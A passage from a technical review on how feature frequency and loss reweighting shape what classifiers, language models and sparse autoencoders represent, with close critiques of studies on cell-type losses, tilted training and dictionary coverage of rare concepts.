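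The best loss improved the F1 score by 9.9% in the multiple sclerosis collection but by only 0.9% in the Zheng68K blood cell collection. Dong and Zhong attribute the difference to the number of training examples in each rare class. Across 19 rare classes, the logarithm of this number had a correlation of −0.77 with the best loss's gain over cross-entropy, so smaller classes tended to gain more. They left out four classes with an F1 score below 0.2 under every loss. Including these weakened the correlation to −0.53, so class size accounted for about 28% of the variation in gains instead of 59%.

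The way the gain was calculated may exaggerate the correlation. Each class's gain was the highest of six scores minus the cross-entropy score, which was one of the six, so it could never be negative. If the scores of small classes vary more by chance, their highest score will be further above the cross-entropy score even when no loss really helps. Large classes may also have had less room for improvement. A fairer test would choose the best loss on one set of runs and measure its gain on another.

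Two of the four excluded classes, phagocytes and oligodendrocyte C, had only three training examples each. Classifiers trained with each loss mostly failed on them. Dong and Zhong also measured the embeddings. The phagocytes formed a tight cluster, but inside the region occupied by other cell types. Oligodendrocyte C was spread out, with neighbours from ten classes.

Dong and Zhong then trained linear classifiers on the embeddings from the cross-entropy model. For both oligodendrocyte C and phagocytes, these classifiers did better than the model's own output layer under any of the six losses, with F1 scores between 0.175 and 0.465. Dong and Zhong conclude that the losses leave usable information in the embeddings. But the linear classifiers learned from labelled test cells, which included 34 oligodendrocyte C cells and 82 phagocytes. With five-fold cross-validation, each classifier trained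 on about 27 or 66 cells of the class, whereas the model had only three. The comparison shows that the embeddings separate these cells to some degree, but not that a better loss could have found the boundary from three examples.

For microglia, another rare cell type, the Geneformer model had an F1 score of 0 after training with cross-entropy, but between 0.84 and 0.87 with inverse-frequency or effective-number weights. A linear classifier on the cross-entropy embeddings reached 0.844, so the embeddings already separated microglia well even though the output layer never identified them correctly. In this case, reweighting may have mainly corrected the output layer without giving the class a new direction in the embeddings. The study didn't test this by comparing the angles of the output vectors with and without reweighting.

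### Weighting tokens by their loss

In a language model, the classes are tokens, and weighting them by inverse frequency would change the probabilities the model learns. If token t has weight w_t and probability p_t in a given context, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability is proportional to w_t·p_t. Suppose "the" is the next token 30% of the time in some context and 5% of the time overall, while a rare name is next 0.1% of the time in that context and 0.0001% overall. With inverse-frequency weights, the model would give the name about 167 times the probability of "the", although "the" is 300 times as likely to come next.

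Token frequencies also don't measure how rare a skill is, since a difficult arithmetic problem can have a common digit as its answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, therefore used each token's loss as a proxy for the rarity of the skill needed to predict it. They based this on the observation that networks tend to learn frequent skills first, so at any point in training the rare ones have higher losses.

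In one experiment, a small network learned two independent tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. It made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. The delay also occurred in a simplified model where the two tasks had orthogonal directions in weight space, so overlap between the tasks wasn't necessary for it. The length of the delay depended on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rare task was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, the rare task took at most about twice as long as the common one. The delay with Adam was in between.

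Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text for 10,000 steps. For the first part of training, they weighted each token's loss by its own value, then switched to the ordinary loss. Weighting for the first 2,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, lowered the validation loss most compared with ordinary training. Weighting for longer reduced the improvement and could even slow training. The learning rate also rose for the first 2,000 steps, so the best switching point might depend on that schedule.

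Liu and colleagues suggest that noisy tokens cause the later harm. Some tokens, such as an arbitrary name or a random string, are impossible to predict however long the model trains. Their losses stay high while those of learnable tokens fall, so they get a growing share of the total weight. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation by removing such tokens.

Weighting by loss also changes the best prediction even when the data contain no errors. If a context has two possible continuations with probabilities of 90% and 10%, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts those probabilities. The weighted loss ℓ² is lowest at about 71% and 29% (calculated for this report), because it penalizes large losses more heavily. These predictions raise the ordinary cross-entropy by about 0.11 nats. The model can correct them after training returns to the ordinary loss, but longer weighting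 leaves less time for this.

The experiment measured only loss, so it didn't test whether rare tokens or skills got more distinct directions, and faster learning doesn't require them. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time, making its task rare. An ordinary network learned the two tasks one after the other. A network built with a separate part for each task learned them in parallel, but there the architecture, rather than the loss, separated the tasks.

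### Adversarial training and the number of features

Adversarial training changes the inputs instead of the loss weights. For each training example, it searches for a small change to the input that increases the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered input. Elhage and colleagues suggested that attackers exploit the interference between overlapping features. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

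Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it can have either effect, depending on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations and calculated the fraction pᵢ of the total activation that belonged to each learned feature. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

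F is 50 if 50 features are equally active, and lower if a few of them account for most of the activation. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In 100 toy networks, the values from sparse autoencoders correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with those calculated directly from the weights.

One set of experiments used image classifiers of different sizes on tasks with 2 to 10 classes. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks, but could reduce it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Small single-layer networks lost features even on easy tasks, while large ones gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half their features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When the network was a quarter of its usual width, the deep layers no longer gained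 features.

Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it keeps fewer, more robust features. The pattern had exceptions. Moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features in cases where stronger training reduced it, and some networks had fewer features on two-class than on three-class tasks.

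Capacity also mattered in experiments with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half, with the largest reductions in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature has to be spread across several neurons to persist when some are switched off, which leaves less room for other features.

These experiments counted features but didn't measure the angles between their directions. Rare features also barely affect the count. Suppose 100 common features share 99% of the total activation equally, and 100 rare ones share the remaining 1%. The effective number of features is then about 106, so losing all 100 rare features would reduce it by only about 6. A network could therefore drop many rare features with little change in the measured superposition, or gain features overall while losing rare ones.

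## Frequency and reweighting in sparse autoencoders

Bereska and colleagues got their feature counts for classifiers from sparse autoencoders, as did Sarkar and Deka for Pythia-410M. A sparse autoencoder is also a network with a training loss and a limited number of directions, so feature frequency affects what it learns. It can miss a rare feature even if the language model represents that feature.

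### How the autoencoder's loss assigns directions

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector a of one layer at each token. The model's own weights stay fixed. The autoencoder's encoder turns each vector into a list of M numbers, with M usually many times the layer's width:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·a + bᵢ)

Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from this list:

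â = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder vectors eᵢ, the decoder directions dᵢ and the biases. The decoder directions form a dictionary with M entries. Ideally, only a few entries are active on any token, and each stands for one feature of the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimized the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values of fᵢ on each token.

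Nothing in this loss refers to the model's features. An original calculation shows what an entry for one of them is worth. Suppose a feature has frequency p and, when active, adds a vector of length s that is orthogonal to everything else. Without an entry, it adds s² to the error each time. With an entry of length 1, the best code is s − λ/2, and the loss is λs − λ²/4. The entry therefore lowers the average loss by

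p(s − λ/2)²

provided that s is above λ/2. A weaker feature never earns an entry, however common it is. Above that strength, the value of an entry is proportional to the feature's frequency, so an autoencoder with too few entries does best by leaving out rare features first, unless they are unusually strong.

The autoencoder may also give an entry to a combination of features that already have their own entries. If two orthogonal features of strength 1 are active together, one entry along their sum can replace two codes of about 1 with a single code of about 1.4, which lowers the penalty. With λ = 0.2, this lowers the loss by 0.107 each time the pair occurs. Adding an entry for a feature of strength 1 that has none lowers the loss by 0.81 each time it occurs. If the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the missing feature, the pair gets the next entry, even though the model has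 no separate direction for it.

### How common a concept must be to get an entry

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million dictionary entries, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

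Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could list every London borough and name many streets in some of them, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. This is good evidence that the dictionary missed some information stored in the model. It doesn't prove that the middle layer had a separate direction for each missing borough, because the model could store that information in other layers or in combinations of features.

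To see whether frequency explained the gaps, the researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept they

1. gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five entries most active on the last token
2. had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what activates each entry
3. asked a person whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing.

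A general entry for mid-20th-century physicists would not count as an entry for Richard Feynman. The researchers estimated how often each concept occurred by searching for its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. This search also produced false matches for words such as "lead".

Common concepts nearly always had an entry, and very rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive entries. An entry counts as alive if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table gives approximate values calculated from the reported sizes and shares of dead entries.

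| Dictionary size | Dead entries | Alive entries | Even chance of an entry at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues divided out the number of alive entries, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive entries. They speculate that this is linked to Zipf's law, by which the frequency of the n-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/n. If concepts follow the same law and a dictionary holds the most common ones, the frequency of its rarest concept would be inversely proportional to its number of entries.

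But a shortage of entries can't be the whole explanation, because the largest dictionary lacked many concepts even though about 22 million of its entries were dead. The number of alive entries depends on training, so better training might revive dead entries and find rarer concepts at the same dictionary size. Some entries counted as dead may also have represented rare features. An entry that responds only to a word with a frequency of 1 in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never activating in a random sample of 10 million tokens.

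Larger dictionaries also divide common concepts more finely. One entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also added new entries, such as a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart near San Francisco in the smallest dictionary. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined how consistently entries respond to texts similar to those that activate them. In autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, this sensitivity was lower on average in larger dictionaries, even after adjusting for differences in frequency.

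The autoencoders' training text closely resembled the model's own, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether rare concepts lacked entries because the model represented them poorly or because they seldom appeared in the autoencoder's training text. But all three dictionaries used the same model, so the model can't explain why the threshold fell from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 12 million. Many concepts between those frequencies must have been present in the activations even though the smallest dictionary missed them. For concepts that even the largest dictionary missed, both explanations remain possible.

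### Retrieving text about rare concepts

In a toy network, a researcher can give a rare feature a higher loss weight because every feature has its own output. An autoencoder's outputs are instead the coordinates of the model's activations, and nobody knows in advance which direction belongs to a rare feature, so weighting is easy only if the important quantity is itself a coordinate. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding texts on which language models perform differently, appends two probabilities to a long text embedding before training an autoencoder on both. The embedding would have dominated the squared error, so the researchers scaled up the probabilities until they made up 70% of the input's total magnitude. Multiplying a coordinate by c is equivalent to weighting its squared error by c².

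When the features' directions are unknown, a simple option is to change the autoencoder's training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with an autoencoder trained on general text. They use a few examples of a subject to retrieve related passages from a large corpus, then continue training on those passages. This raises the frequency of the subject's features in the autoencoder's training, much as weighting the examples would, but not in the language model's.

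One experiment used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of training data for a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2b. Concept coverage was estimated from the ten output tokens that each dictionary entry promoted most. Many more of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one of these lists than when the autoencoder was trained the same way on unselected text. This is indirect evidence, since an entry can promote a token without representing the concept behind it.

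A second experiment tested whether the new entries were useful. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then removed the dictionary entries that contributed most to predicting gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on the worst of these four groups was 24.4% before removal, 76.0% with the general autoencoders and 88.5% with the specialized ones. After the researchers retrained the classifier, the difference nearly disappeared (89.0% and 89.5%).

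The gain of 12.5 percentage points came from training on retrieved text with the ordinary average loss, so it isn't evidence for the tilted loss that Muhamed and colleagues also propose. The general autoencoders in this comparison received no extra training on random text, so part of the gain may have come from longer training.

### Tilted empirical risk minimization

Even within retrieved text, the average loss favours the most common features. Tilted empirical risk minimization replaces the average over N examples with losses Lᵢ by

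(1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ)]

As the tilt t approaches 0, the formula gives the ordinary average loss, and as t tends to infinity, it gives the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating the formula shows that example i gets a weight proportional to exp(tLᵢ) in each training step. If two examples have losses of 1.00 and 1.01, a tilt of 500 gives the second about 148 times the weight of the first. Weighting each example by its own loss, as in the language-model experiment of Liu and colleagues, would give the second 1% more weight.

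Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. At one billion, the worst example in the batch determines almost the entire step. A rare feature without an entry can then affect training as much as a common one, but only on steps where it occurs. A feature active once in a million tokens would appear about four times in 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, the settings of the physics experiment. Tilting also gives more weight to any example with high error, even when the cause is not a rare feature but, for example, a token on which unusually many features are active.

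The researchers first compared tilted and ordinary training on a language model with 1 million parameters. Tilting lowered the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, while the average error rose slightly. The dictionary directions were also more spread out, and it took 40 principal components to account for their variation, compared with 21 after ordinary training. But the dictionary had only 64 entries, and 16 of them were active on each token, so the test provides little evidence about features that occur once in a million tokens.

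On Gemma-2b, rare tokens made up a larger share of those the tilted dictionaries covered, for both physics and toxic text. But the researchers scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1, so the share could rise because the dictionary covered more rare tokens or fewer common ones. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well with tilted autoencoders as with untilted ones only within a narrow range of sparsity, which for physics was 85 to 100 active entries per token.

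Tilting also produced broader entries. Given a short description of an entry, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could predict more accurately which passages would activate it. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a gain in recall at the expense of precise control. Because its entries are broader, a tilted dictionary can also reconstruct a rare concept better without giving it its own entry, by including it in one that covers several others. Nobody else appears to have published a test of tilted training for sparse autoencoders.

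### Penalties that depend on activity

The sparsity penalty can also differ between entries. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, give entry i a penalty of λ₁wᵢfᵢ, with

wᵢ = (h_ref/h̄ᵢ)^γ

limited to values between 0.01 and 10. Here h̄ᵢ is a running average of the entry's activity, and h_ref is the average for the most active entries. The loss also includes λ₂Σfᵢ², a penalty on the squares of all the codes.

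The stated aim is to prevent dead entries. An entry that is negative before the ReLU on every input gets no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it. The formula gives underused entries a higher penalty and frequently active ones a lower penalty, but Chaudhry and colleagues describe the reverse when they discuss their results. On Llama 3.1 8B they set γ to 0.5 and calculated h_ref from the most active 5% of entries. An entry with 1% of the reference activity then gets a weight of 10, and every entry outside the top 5% gets a weight of at least 1. By the earlier calculation, a weight of 10 also multiplies the minimum strength a feature needs to get an entry by ten. If the experiments used the published formula, the scheme made it harder for rare features to get entries.

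Chaudhry and colleagues note that an entry inactive early in training could get the maximum penalty and disappear, so they kept the penalty uniform for the first 4,000 steps. The table compares their autoencoder with TopK.

| Model and target number of active entries | Dead entries, TopK | Dead entries, adaptive penalty | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
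| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The adaptive penalty left fewer dead entries in five of the six comparisons but reconstructed the activations less accurately in all six. The TopK autoencoders trained without the auxiliary loss that researchers usually add to revive dead entries, so the comparison overstates the adaptive penalty's advantage over common practice.

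The squared penalty may be the reason entries stay alive. Splitting a code equally between two similar entries halves its squared penalty, so several entries can stay active by sharing one common feature. On Pythia-70M, adaptive weights without the squared penalty often led to collapsed dictionaries, while the squared penalty without adaptive weights left more than 200 entries active per token. Chaudhry and colleagues didn't test whether the additional live entries stood for rare concepts, so a lower share of dead entries isn't evidence that the dictionary represents more of those concepts.

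### From the dictionary to the model

The main objection to using any of these schemes as evidence about superposition is that they change only the autoencoder. They can help a researcher find a rare feature by giving it a dictionary entry, but the language model is frozen, so the feature's representation vector, its overlaps with other features and its share of the layer's capacity stay the same.

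Dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the 50 most important entries across autoencoders trained from different random starts. For one type of autoencoder on GPT-2, only 11% of these entries recurred between runs. With an added penalty on the codes used for reconstruction, 98% recurred, and the reconstructions were slightly better. Entries that recur are easier to trust, but a loss can also produce the same artificial combination of features every time.

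The overlaps between dictionary directions also depend on the autoencoder. Chaudhry and colleagues measured each entry's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other entry. At about 128 active entries on Llama, the 90th percentile of this measure was 0.44 with TopK and 0.22 with the adaptive penalty. On Pythia-70M at about 32 active entries, the adaptive penalty instead raised it from 0.33 to 0.63. These measurements therefore can't simply be treated as the overlaps between the model's own features.

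*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives conditions under which the autoencoder's dictionary directions match the model's feature directions. It assumes that the features are independent and equally frequent, that no two feature vectors have a positive dot product, and that the autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. As the features become extremely sparse, using the model's own feature vectors as the dictionary minimizes the reconstruction error. This solution is unique, up to the order of the entries, if the dictionary has exactly as many entries as the model has features. In a language model, nobody knows how many features there are, and they differ greatly in frequency.

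When several features are active at once, even the correct dictionary can give wrong strengths. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three features has its own dimension, and the other two share a dimension and point in opposite directions. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the autoencoder recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The paper proposes to reduce such errors by giving less weight to activation coordinates that mix more features, and reports that this makes the dictionary entries more interpretable. But no weighting of the autoencoder's loss can recover the true strengths in this example, because the model produces the same activations for both sets of strengths.

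Inferring what a model represents from a dictionary therefore requires more evidence, and how much depends on the claim. To show that the model represents a rare feature, a researcher can check that autoencoders of different types and with different random starts also learn an entry for it, and that changing the activations along its direction changes the model's output as expected. Templeton and colleagues did this second check for a number of entries. To argue that the model lacks a feature, the researcher would have to show that an autoencoder still misses it after training on plenty of text that contains it, and that other decoding methods can't recover it either.

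Comparing a dictionary entry with all the others wouldn't show that its feature has its own dimension, because a dictionary that explains 65% of the variance could miss features that lie in the other 35%.

To show that a feature's frequency changes how much space it gets in a model, a researcher would have to train at least two language models that differ only in how often the feature occurs in their training text. The researcher would then train autoencoders on both models with the same text, size and loss, using several random starts for each model. If the feature's direction overlapped less with others in the model trained on more examples of it, and the difference exceeded the variation between random starts, the model's training data would be the likely cause. Templeton and colleagues instead compared dictionaries of different sizes on a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so their thresholds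 describe the dictionaries better than they describe the model.
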